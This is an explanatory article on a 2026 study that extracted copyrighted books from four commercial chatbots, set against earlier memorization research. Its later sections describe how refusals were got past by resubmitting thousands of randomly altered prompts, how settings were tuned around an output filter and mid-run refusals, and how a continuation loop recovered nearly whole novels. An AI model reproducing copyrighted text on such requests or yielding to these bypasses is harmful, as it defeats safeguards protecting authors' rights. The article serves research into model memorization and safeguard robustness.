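# How Stanford and Yale researchers extracted whole books from commercial chatbots

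## Memorization in language models and how it was measured before the study

In August and September 2025, Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang, of Stanford and Yale, tried to extract the text of thirteen books from four commercial language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking. Gemini and Grok did so at once, but Claude and GPT-4.1 first required a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In January 2026 the researchers reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that most attempts on books in copyright recovered a tenth of the text or less, but that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned four books almost whole, including 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The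 experiment was part of a line of research that began around 2020, which supplied most of its vocabulary and some of its method.

### How a model writes, and what it can memorize

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far. Tokens, the units a model reads and writes, are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. An English word averages about 1.3 or 1.4 tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Meta's first Llama models). A separate rule, the decoding method, then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from only the few dozen most likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. The program then adds the chosen token to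 the text and repeats the process.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers run the model over a great deal of text and adjust the parameters slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model that did this perfectly would memorize what follows every stretch of text in its training set. Real models memorize far less, if only because the training text is much too large to fit in the parameters.

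Researchers in this field use "memorization" more narrowly than "learning", to mean that a model's parameters encode specific training text that someone can recover from the model. A model that puts the correct zip code after a San Francisco address has also memorized something, but these researchers are interested in particular passages rather than facts that appear in a great many documents.

Extraction means prompting a model so that it reproduces memorized training text exactly or almost exactly. A successful extraction is evidence of memorization, because if the model outputs a long, distinctive passage that was not in the prompt, the text must have been in its parameters. A failed extraction proves much less, since the passage may be absent from the parameters or the researcher may have used the wrong prompt, which has turned out to be a common reason for failure.

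### Open-weight models, production models and safeguards

The experiments a researcher can run depend on their access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it themselves, so a researcher can read the probability of every token, choose the decoding method and repeat a run exactly. A production model is a language model that a company sells as a service with safeguards around it. The company keeps the parameters on its own machines, and users can reach the model only through a chat page or an API, the paid interface through which a program sends prompts and receives replies.

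The first, long round of training produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Companies usually train a production model further before they sell it, so that it answers questions in conversation and declines certain requests. These refusals are one of the two kinds of safeguard that matter for books. The other is an output filter, a check outside the model that blocks certain replies, such as recited copyrighted text. The filter can stop a page of a novel from reaching the user even when the model generates it without refusing.

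### The first large extraction, from GPT-2

Around 2020, the common view was that large language models memorized hardly any of their training text, because they showed little overfitting. A model that had memorized its training text should predict that text much better than new text of the same kind, and the large models did not. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of web pages, and its average prediction error was only about 10% lower on those pages than on pages outside its training data. Carlini and colleagues argued that a model could have memorized some passages even if the average difference was small, and they searched for such passages.

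They generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2, using three sampling methods, and searched for samples to which the model gave an unusually high probability. High probability alone was a poor guide, because dull text, such as one phrase repeated over and over, is easy to predict without memorization. So they compared GPT-2's probabilities with other measures of predictability. One of these came from an ordinary file-compression program. Text that GPT-2 predicted easily but the program could barely shrink was a good candidate. They took 1,800 candidates from the top of the rankings, searched the web for them by hand, and sent them all to OpenAI's researchers to compare with the training data. They identified 604 distinct memorized passages, a third of the candidates. With the best combination of methods, the share was two thirds.

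Most of this was mundane text such as news, log files, licence texts and forum posts. Thirty-two passages held contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. The samples were only 256 tokens long, but when Carlini and colleagues started from a memorized snippet of source code and let the model keep generating, they recovered all 1,450 lines of the file. Evidently, even a model that is tiny by current standards could in principle reproduce long texts.

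Two of their side observations have held up in later work. The first is that models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. A single web page in GPT-2's training set listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. The full-size model reproduced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times on that page, while the smallest GPT-2, with under a tenth of the parameters, reproduced none. The second is that the prompt affects how much of the text stored in a model's parameters it reproduces. When they gave GPT-2 the digits 3.14159 and took the most probable token at each step, it continued correctly through 25 digits of pi. With the prompt "pi is 3.14159", it continued correctly through 799.

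### The 50-token test

A count of confirmed finds gives only a minimum for how much a model has memorized. Six hundred passages is a tiny fraction of 40 gigabytes, and nobody knew how much the search had missed. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues instead started from text they knew was in the training set and checked whether the model could finish it.

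The version of this test that became standard uses a sequence of 100 tokens from the training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, and compares the next 50 it generates with the 50 that follow in the original text, the suffix. The sequence counts as extracted only if all 50 match. Fifty tokens is about 38 words of ordinary prose, which is a short quotation, but an exact match of that length is unlikely to be a coincidence.

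Some text, though, is so predictable that a model can complete it without having memorized it. To see how much this inflated their counts, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile, and to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection. A GPT-Neo model of about GPT-2's size completed 40% of the passages correctly and GPT-2 completed about 6%, so most of GPT-Neo's score came from memorization. The passages GPT-2 completed were largely number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

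The largest model they tested, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. On a set of passages that they had weighted toward repeated text, the share a model could finish rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and it also rose steadily with the number of copies in the training data. GPT-J finished 33% of these passages from a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% from a prefix of 450, so a test with short prefixes understates what a model has memorized, possibly by a lot. Only someone who already has the training text can run the test.

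Developers nonetheless took it up for the reports they publish with new models, typically as one average over the training data.

### Training text from ChatGPT

All of these models continued whatever text they received, whereas ChatGPT was built to reply in a conversation. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), including Cooper, a co-author of the later book study, tested whether this difference made ChatGPT safer. They explain that in a chat system the user's words arrive inside a turn of conversation, and the model starts its reply after a marker that opens its own turn, so the user cannot make it continue directly from half a sentence. The model's training may also lead it to decline or change the subject.

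They first asked ChatGPT to repeat a scrap of web text and continue it. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, only 0.02% were part of a 50-token copy of text in their comparison collection, the lowest rate of any model they tested. They then found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally, after which some of its output was raw training text. Copied text appeared about 150 times as often with this prompt.

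Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and collected over 10,000 distinct passages, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems and the personal details of dozens of people. The longest verbatim string, a website's terms of service, ran to slightly over 4,000 characters, which is roughly 700 words or a couple of pages of a book. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. This must have missed many passages, because when they searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150, while the automatic comparison had found 70. They notified OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and held the paper back for 90 days. The prompt worked on no other production model they tried.

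The most useful part of the paper for the later work on books is a smaller experiment. Nasr and colleagues took a thousand long passages that ChatGPT had certainly memorized, because it had just produced them. They gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens and checked whether it would supply the rest. This is the standard test, though many of the prefixes were long. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages and came within a few tokens on another 4%. A related model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, completed 75% of the same passages.

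A chat model can fail the standard 50-token test on more than nine in ten of the passages it has memorized. The most likely explanation is that conversational training hid the text without removing it. A low score on the test was therefore almost no help in determining what a chatbot had memorized.

The test missed memorized passages in open models too. When Nasr and colleagues used the cruder method of prompting GPT-J with random bits of Wikipedia, they recovered only about a third of the passages that the test had identified as memorized, but they also found 618 that it had missed.

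### Book by book through open-weight models

By 2025 memorization had become an issue in court, where authors' lawyers described models as copying machines and developers' lawyers described memorization as a rare fault. An average over a whole training set could not show how much of a particular author's book a model had memorized, so Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured memorization one book at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The first version, posted on 18 May 2025, covered 13 models, and the 2026 version covers 14 models and 200 books. The main finding is the same in both versions: most models memorize little of most books, with a few books as exceptions.

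The books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing and became part of the Pile. Meta has documented training the first Llama models on Books3. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 of their 200 titles at random. They picked the other 100 by hand, including popular books, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta, because they suspected that results would differ for popular books. The 200 are therefore not representative of Books3, and they probably include more heavily memorized books than a random 200 would.

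#### From yes or no to a probability

The standard test gives a yes or a no. But a model that samples its tokens may produce a passage on one run and miss it on the next, and how often it succeeds is exactly what one would like to know. Cooper and colleagues used a method from earlier work by Jamie Hayes and others that measures this directly. For a passage $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $k$ tokens, the probability that the model produces the exact suffix is

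$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}),$$

that is, the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, times the probability of the next token given everything before it, and so on to the end. With an open-weight model nobody has to generate any text to find this out. The researcher runs the model once over the known passage, reads off the probabilities and multiplies.

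Such products shrink quickly as tokens are added. If a model gave each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, which is high for a choice among tens of thousands, the whole suffix would have a probability of about 0.5%. Memorized text can have a much higher probability. A well-known sentence in *The Great Gatsby* describes careless people who "smashed up things and creatures and then retreated". The 30-billion-parameter version of the first Llama gave the true 32-token ending of that sentence a probability above 35%, so about one attempt in three would produce it word for word. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, would need over 62 attempts on average.

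Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because to reach it a model has to give the right token an average probability of about 87%, fifty times in a row. They moved a 100-token window through each book in overlapping steps and calculated the suffix's probability at every position. From these probabilities they calculated the book's coverage, which is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability was above a chosen threshold.

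#### What they found

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized a handful of the 200 books almost in full, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, whose coverage was about 96%. Many books had coverage above 10%, though most were below 2%. The model had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, a figure that on its own would fit the "rare fault" description.

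Two books that were both in the training data of the same three models show the contrast most clearly. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The columns give coverage when Cooper and colleagues counted only passages with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
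| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B would return the next 50 tokens correctly at least half the time for over 43% of *Harry Potter*. Pythia 12B, an open research model trained on the same book, had memorized almost none of it. Size explains only part of the gap, since Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorized much less. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size. Developers' training choices, such as whether to remove duplicate text, presumably account for much of this difference, although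 Cooper and colleagues could not isolate the cause for any given book.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the results depend on prefix length, as they did in 2022. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with the usual 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Longer prefixes do not make everything extractable, since coverage of other books levelled off well short of 100%, but a coverage of 2% at 50 tokens is a lower bound on how much the model has memorized.

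Cooper and colleagues tested whether the procedure reported memorization where there was none by running negative controls, cases in which it should find nothing. They ran it on Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, and on Llama models with four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the models. For one of the 2025 novels, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations registered. Among the roughly 62,000 other windows, the most probable suffix was about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. For Phi 4, only famous passages that appear all over the web registered, such as lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. The model probably did memorize these from other sources. The threshold therefore looks very conservative, and the true extent of memorization is almost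 certainly higher than the published figures.

#### A whole book from its first few words

High coverage does not by itself mean that a model can recite a book, because the sliding window supplies 50 tokens of the real text at every position. Extracting half of a novel this way would require already having the other half, so it is not a practical way to obtain the text. Recitation is also much harder than the coverage figures suggest, since errors compound. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 99.9%, the chance of sampling a fairly short novel of 100,000 tokens without an error would be less than one in 10^43.

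Cooper and colleagues tried it anyway with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Llama 3.1 70B. Instead of sampling, they used beam search, which tracked eight candidate continuations at once and chose the one with the highest overall probability. Beam search involves no chance, so the same prompt always gives the same output. They started with six tokens from the book's first line and had the model generate 50 tokens at a time. They added each piece to the next prompt and dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on, the prompt contained only text the model had generated.

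The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The differences were mostly in spacing, capital letters and the marks for italics, with an occasional skipped line. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers' program inserted the next chapter's heading and let it continue.

It is an extreme case, as they acknowledge, and most of the books they tested gave very different results. They also had to try a few configurations before one worked. But it showed that a language model can memorize an entire modern novel and reproduce it from a short prompt.

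### Why this left the question open for chatbots

None of this earlier work carried over directly to commercial chatbots. Cooper and colleagues had tested only models that continue text, whereas commercial chatbots are trained for conversation. The ChatGPT experiment had already shown that this training can thoroughly defeat a test based on unfinished sentences. A chatbot's failure to complete a passage from *1984* would therefore be very weak evidence that the book was absent from its parameters.

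The better measurement was also unavailable. It requires the probability of each token, and the APIs that Ahmed and colleagues used gave them only text. In principle, one can estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times. But a passage right at the 0.1% threshold appears about once in a thousand requests, and a single novel has tens of thousands of windows. Each book would therefore take tens of millions of paid requests, even if the chatbot complied.

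For a similar reason, researchers could not simply apply beam search, the deterministic method that had reproduced *Harry Potter*, to Claude or GPT-4.1. Someone who runs Llama on their own hardware can choose any decoding method, but customers of a production model can change only a few settings, such as the maximum length of a reply and the degree of randomness. The available settings vary by company.

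Commercial chatbots also had refusals and output filters, which bare open-weight models lack and which companies had added partly to stop their systems from reciting copyrighted text. ChatGPT's safeguards had failed in 2023, but the output consisted of many unrelated fragments that nobody had chosen in advance, the longest of them a couple of pages. No published work had tried to recover one particular book, in order and at length, from a model behind working safeguards.

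## The first phase, which tested whether a model would continue a book's opening

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books in two phases. In the first, they gave a model the opening words of a book and tested whether it would continue with roughly the right text. If it did, they moved on to the second phase, in which they repeatedly asked for more; otherwise, they recorded a failure and stopped. The first phase required few resources, but it determined which combinations of model and book they pursued. For two of the models, they also had to deal with refusals in this phase.

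### The four models and the thirteen books

Companies can change a production model at any time, so the researchers tested the same books on all four models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The models' knowledge cutoffs, roughly when their training data ends, were June 2024 for GPT-4.1, October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, November 2024 for Grok 3 and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Eleven of the thirteen books are under copyright in the United States: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. The researchers took the text of all thirteen from Books3, which appeared in 2020, years before the earliest cutoff.

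The companies have not disclosed exactly what they trained these models on, so the researchers had to guess which books to try. Court cases and the companies' public statements suggested that the training data very likely included books. The researchers mostly chose titles that Cooper and colleagues had found were heavily memorized by another model, Llama 3.1 70B.

This selection makes sense for testing whether anyone can extract a book from a chatbot, since failures on obscure books would have left the question open. But it can't be used to estimate how much of a typical book a chatbot can reproduce. These books were exceptions even for Llama, so a list made up mostly of them will almost certainly give higher figures than a random sample would.

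Models also differ in which books they memorize, so the list may well omit books that a commercial model had memorized and Llama had not. Nobody looked for those. Thirteen books are too few to support general claims about books, and Ahmed and colleagues make none. They report what happened with a particular model, book and run.

### The seed and the score

For each book, the researchers took a seed, usually the first sentence or two, and split it into a prefix and a target suffix. They sent the model the prefix with an instruction to continue the text exactly as it appears in the original work, and allowed a reply of up to 1,000 tokens, or about 740 words. They held back the suffix so they could check the reply against it. In the main experiments, the prefix was the only text from the book they supplied in either phase.

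The ChatGPT experiment had shown that a chat model seldom completes a fragment of text given without instructions, so the researchers explicitly told the model to continue the text.

They then looked for the longest unbroken run of words that occurred in both the suffix and the reply, and divided its length by the length of the suffix:

$$s = \frac{\text{words in the longest run shared by suffix and reply}}{\text{words in the suffix}}$$

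Each reply received a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and it passed if the score was at least 0.6. For example, if the suffix is 20 words long, a reply that contains 13 of those words in an unbroken run scores 0.65 and passes, while one with a run of 11 scores 0.55 and fails.

The run can occur anywhere in the reply, so a polite remark before the text doesn't lower the score. But a single wrong word in the middle of the suffix can make a reply fail. If a reply gets only the tenth of the 20 words wrong, its longest run is 10 words, and it fails with a score of 0.5.

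Ahmed and colleagues define the score in words, but their program seems to have counted characters. GPT-4.1's best score on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, for instance, was 0.914474, or 139 divided by 152, which no shorter suffix could give. A suffix of 152 words would be much longer than a sentence or two, whereas 152 characters is about 27 words. The other imperfect scores they list all fit suffixes of 143 to 154 units. If the program did count characters, a passing reply needed a matching run of about 90 characters, or some 16 words.

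The researchers chose 0.6 because they found in early trials that the second phase had no chance of working when the first reply scored lower.

The researchers took a pass to mean only that the second phase was worth trying, and did not count it as extraction. A run of 12 or 16 words is well short of the 38 or so that researchers in this field usually require. The openings of famous novels are also among their most quoted sentences, so a model could have memorized the first line of *1984* from essays and quotation sites without any training on the novel itself. The researchers based their claims of extraction on the much longer text they collected over both phases.

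### Which models complied

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. The researchers sent one request per book, and both models passed the test for twelve of the thirteen books. Ahmed and colleagues call this remarkable, and it is, because they did not hide the purpose of the request. They did not try a jailbreak on either model and note that one might have changed how much text they recovered.

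Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers resubmitted the request to them in up to 10,000 randomly altered forms per book, until a reply matched the suffix well enough. Claude then passed the test for the same twelve books as Gemini and Grok, and GPT-4.1 passed for ten.

The table gives the number of the attempt that produced the best score for each book, with the score itself in brackets.

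| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 6 (1.00) | 5 (1.00) |
| *Frankenstein* | 43 (1.00) | 24 (1.00) |
| *The Hobbit* | 23 (1.00) | 24 (1.00) |
| *Beloved* | 6 (1.00) | 42 (1.00) |
| *1984* | 6 (1.00) | 183 (1.00) |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 6 (0.61) | 213 (0.61) |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 6 (1.00) | 1,405 (1.00) |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 258 (1.00) | 5,179 (0.91) |
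| *A Game of Thrones* | 6 (1.00) | 7,842 (0.97) |
| *The Hunger Games* | 23 (1.00) | 9,949 (0.88) |
| *Catch-22* | 23 (1.00) | failed (0.53) |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 2,143 (0.65) | failed (0.28) |

Refusals did not reliably stop repeated attempts with either model. Claude needed at most 258 attempts for eleven of its twelve books. GPT-4.1 needed thousands for several books, which is too many to type by hand, but a script can send them automatically. Even 10,000 attempts were very cheap, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

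It is much harder to tell from these numbers which model was more robust. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1, about twenty times as many, but *The Great Gatsby* took 6 on Claude and 5 on GPT-4.1. Ahmed and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 almost always needed significantly more attempts, often 10 to 1,000 times as many. Their table supports "often" better than "almost always". Of the ten books on which both models passed, GPT-4.1 needed at least ten times as many attempts for six, but about the same number or slightly fewer for three.

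Luck also has a large effect on such a count. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, the average wait would be 1,000 attempts, but one series of attempts in twenty would succeed within about 50, and another one in twenty would need about 3,000 or more. Two models with identical safeguards could therefore easily produce counts that differ by a factor of ten.

The attempts were probably not independent either. On Claude, the best score came on attempt 6 for six of the books and on attempt 23 for three others, which would be unlikely if the program had drawn new random alterations for each book. It most likely used the same series for every book, and the same few altered requests happened to work. In that case, the twelve counts for Claude are far from twelve separate measurements, and another random series might have given quite different numbers.

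The results are also hard to interpret because a pass required the model both to comply and to produce the right words. A high count or a failure could therefore reflect strong safeguards or weak memorization. GPT-4.1's best score on *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, was 0.28. The model may have refused nearly every time, or it may have complied but written its own version of the scene, and the score does not show which.

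Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success figures from different setups cannot be used to rank systems by safety. One reason is that a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Cooper also worked on the book study, which follows this advice by not ranking its four models. A ranking would need a much larger experiment under the same conditions for every model.

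None of these counts affects the finding that Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak. That finding may also matter legally, because courts may treat text that a model returns on request differently from text that someone got by bypassing its safeguards.

### Whether selection could have produced the matches

With Claude and GPT-4.1, the researchers judged whether a reply was successful by comparing it with the book's actual text. A critic could object that if someone generates up to 10,000 replies and keeps the closest match, the match may come from the selection rather than from the model's memory.

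Arithmetic alone cannot rule out a match by chance. A model never trained on the book would have to guess at least 12 words in a row correctly to match a 20-word suffix. If it guessed each word correctly one time in five, the chance of getting 12 right would be about 4 in a billion, and 10,000 attempts would hardly help. But if the prose were predictable enough for it to guess correctly half the time, the chance would be one in 4,096, and 10,000 independent attempts would produce at least one match about 91% of the time. Real novels are presumably much closer to the first case, but how close depends on the sentence. A negative control, with a book too new for any of the models to have memorized, is a better test.

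The researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel by Gareth Brown released digitally on 31 July 2025. That was six months after Gemini's cutoff, the latest of the four, and a few weeks before the experiments began. The first phase failed on all four models. On Claude and GPT-4.1, it failed even though the researchers again allowed up to 10,000 attempts and chose among the replies in the same way.

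The repeated counts make it unlikely that Claude failed on the control because it kept refusing. If it had kept refusing, the control would reveal little about lucky matches. But if the program used the same series of altered requests for every book, the series included requests that had worked for nine other books. Claude then probably complied with at least some of them here too, and wrote a continuation of its own that did not match Brown's. This argument is weaker for GPT-4.1, whose counts varied much more.

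The results for Gemini and Grok answer the objection even more simply. The researchers had only one reply per book, so they could not pick the best of several, and both models still passed on twelve books. Neither model refused the control, but both failed it, so they evidently could not supply the opening of a novel that was absent from their training data.

The control is only one book, and its opening may be harder to guess than that of *The Hunger Games*, for example. Several controls with openings of varying predictability would have shown better how often false passes occur. An occasional false pass would do limited damage, however, because the researchers used the true text to select a reply only by how well it matched the suffix. Selecting a reply for about 16 to 27 correct words cannot explain thousands of further correct words in the second phase.

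*The Duchess War*, a 2012 historical romance by Courtney Milan, was the only one of the thirteen books that failed the first phase on all four models. Claude and GPT-4.1 each had up to 10,000 attempts at it, as they did with the control. As many as 40,000 altered requests across the two books therefore failed, which shows that the selection step does not find a match for just any novel.

*The Duchess War* is a less clean test than the control because the models may have been trained on it. The book is in Books3, and Cooper and colleagues had included it among their hand-picked titles. The companies may have left it out of their training data, or the models may have been trained on it without memorizing the opening. Claude and GPT-4.1 may also have memorized the opening and refused every time, but that would not explain why Gemini and Grok failed, since they did not refuse.

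## The second phase, which asked for more until the text ran out

If a model continued a book's opening correctly, the researchers asked it for the rest. Their program asked the model to continue, added its reply to the conversation and asked again, hundreds of times in some runs. The researchers supplied no text from the book beyond the opening prefix.

Cooper and colleagues used a similar procedure to have Llama 3.1 70B recite *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Their program helped a little by inserting the chapter headings, whereas Ahmed and colleagues inserted nothing.

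At the end of a run, the program joined the first-phase reply and all the later replies, in order, into one text. The researchers compared this text, including repeated and incorrect passages, with the reference copy of the book from Books3. They then calculated near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, which is roughly the share of the book that the model returned in long, almost exact stretches.

### When a run ended

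The program stopped when the model refused, a reply contained a phrase that marks the end of a book (such as "THE END" or "About the Author"), the company's server returned an error, or the number of requests reached a limit. At first the researchers had checked for the book's real last sentence, but this relied on more of the true text. They switched to end phrases after noticing that Claude often wrote "THE END" on its own when it had recited a whole book.

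The program detected refusals by searching the replies for typical refusal phrases. The published list includes common phrases such as "unable to", which also appears in *Frankenstein* ("Unable to endure the aspect of the being I had created"). But Claude continued for 374 requests on that book and returned nearly all of it, so the program must have applied the list less strictly than the description suggests. Such a check could still have ended a few other runs by mistake.

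The limit was 600 requests for Claude and 200 or 300 for the other models. In early trials, Gemini's and Grok's output had diverged from the book before 300 requests, so a higher limit seemed pointless. For *The Hobbit*, the researchers raised Claude's limit to 1,000 because it was still producing Tolkien's text.

With long books, the limit alone prevented full extraction. *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* has about 198,000 words, and Claude produced about 97,000 over 600 requests, so even a perfect recitation would have stopped just short of halfway.

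### Why a long recitation is hard

If a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.99, it gets 50 in a row right about 60% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, and would do well on the standard test. It gets 1,000 in a row right only about 0.004% of the time.

Ahmed and colleagues give this as a reason for requesting the book in pieces, but splitting the text does not change the overall probability. If each token has a 0.99 chance of being right, a 250-token piece has about an 8% chance. The chance of getting four such pieces right in a row is $0.08^4$, or 0.004%, the same as for 1,000 tokens requested at once. Splitting would help if someone corrected each piece before requesting the next, but nobody did. It does solve a more practical problem, which is that models end their replies long before the end of a novel.

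The researchers also set the randomness of all four models to zero, so that each model would normally pick its most probable token. This prevents a model from straying from the book through a random choice, but it does not help where the most probable token differs from the one in the book. Carlini and colleagues had already found with GPT-2 that choosing tokens this way often failed on long passages.

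To recite a novel exactly, a model must give the correct token a probability extremely close to one at every step, or at least rank it first. A nearly exact recitation requires much less, provided the model can return to the text after a small slip. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. With ordinary sampling, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters had a 0.14 probability of continuing one passage exactly. Including two versions with small slips raised the total to 0.36. The model produced one of those two versions when it always chose the most probable token, so a test that used this method and required an exact match would have recorded a failure.

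A slip can affect the text that follows in a loop like this one, because the wrong word stays in the conversation and the model continues from it. For *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), researchers replaced single tokens in a 50-token prefix with random ones and let a model continue. Replacing one distinctive token in a memorized passage sometimes caused up to 45 more errors in the next 50 tokens. On average, though, the change disrupted memorized passages less than other text, which easily turned into a paraphrase.

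A model's mistakes may also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks unrelated to books and found that they made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the conversation. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. It is unclear how far this applies to recitation, since a strongly memorized book may help a model return to the correct text after an error in a way that an ordinary task does not.

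### Drift

In most runs, the output followed the book for at least part of the first chapter, but it often diverged after that. The model usually went on to write its own story, frequently with the original's characters, themes and plot elements.

The opening of *A Game of Thrones*, for example, includes the sentence "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood." GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt", and went on to narrate a sword fight in its own words. In its run on *Beloved*, Claude produced about 100,000 words, slightly more than the length of the novel, but fewer than 2,000 of them counted as a match.

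Once a model drifted from the book's text, nothing in the loop could correct it. The request to continue did not specify a place in the book, and the most recent text in the conversation was the model's own invention.

The successful runs also had breaks in the matching text. Claude's longest near-verbatim block from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a stretch of matching words with only small gaps, was 6,658 words. Claude returned 95.8% of the book's roughly 82,000 words, so there must have been at least twelve such blocks. This means the output departed from the reference book and rejoined it at least eleven times, with gaps larger than the scoring allows within a block. Some of these breaks may be differences between editions, but it seems very likely that Claude also recovered from real mistakes.

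### Tuning and filters

The researchers adjusted the loop for each model after early trials, some of which triggered safeguards. Gemini's API sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation on the recitation of copyrighted material, indicating that an output filter had blocked the text. Claude refused to continue partway through some early runs. In both cases the researchers found settings that let the runs continue.

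In the final runs, neither Claude nor Gemini refused, though Gemini still returned an occasional empty reply. Grok refused once, at the 24th request for more of *1984*, when it offered to "continue the narrative in a way that respects the source material". All the other refusals came from GPT-4.1.

The choice of settings also affected how much text came back. The researchers tried nine combinations of two Gemini settings on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, found large differences in nv-recall, and used the best combination for every book. Gemini's main result for that book is therefore the best of nine, though a different combination would have recovered more of some other books. Someone who ran the loop once with untuned settings would probably get less of *Harry Potter* than the researchers did. Tuning is acceptable in a study of whether extraction is possible, but it is another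 reason not to read the results as a ranking of the models.

### What a run cost

The API that the researchers used for Claude does not store a conversation between requests. Each request has to include the full conversation so far, according to *Messages examples*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation. (Anthropic has since begun testing an option that stores the conversation for a short time.) Users pay for the tokens they send as well as those they receive, so in a long loop they pay for the same text repeatedly.

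For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the researchers sent Claude 480 requests and received about 118,000 tokens, an average of 245 per reply. The second request resent one earlier reply, the third resent two, and the last resent 479. In total, the resent replies came to

$$245 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 479) = 245 \times \frac{479 \times 480}{2} \approx 28 \text{ million tokens.}$$

The researchers recorded 29 million input tokens. The program also sent the first-phase reply and the requests again each time, which would roughly account for the difference.

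When replies have a fixed length, the total input grows with the square of the number of requests. The second half of the run used about three times as many input tokens as the first half, and by the end the program was sending about 118,000 tokens to get 245 back.

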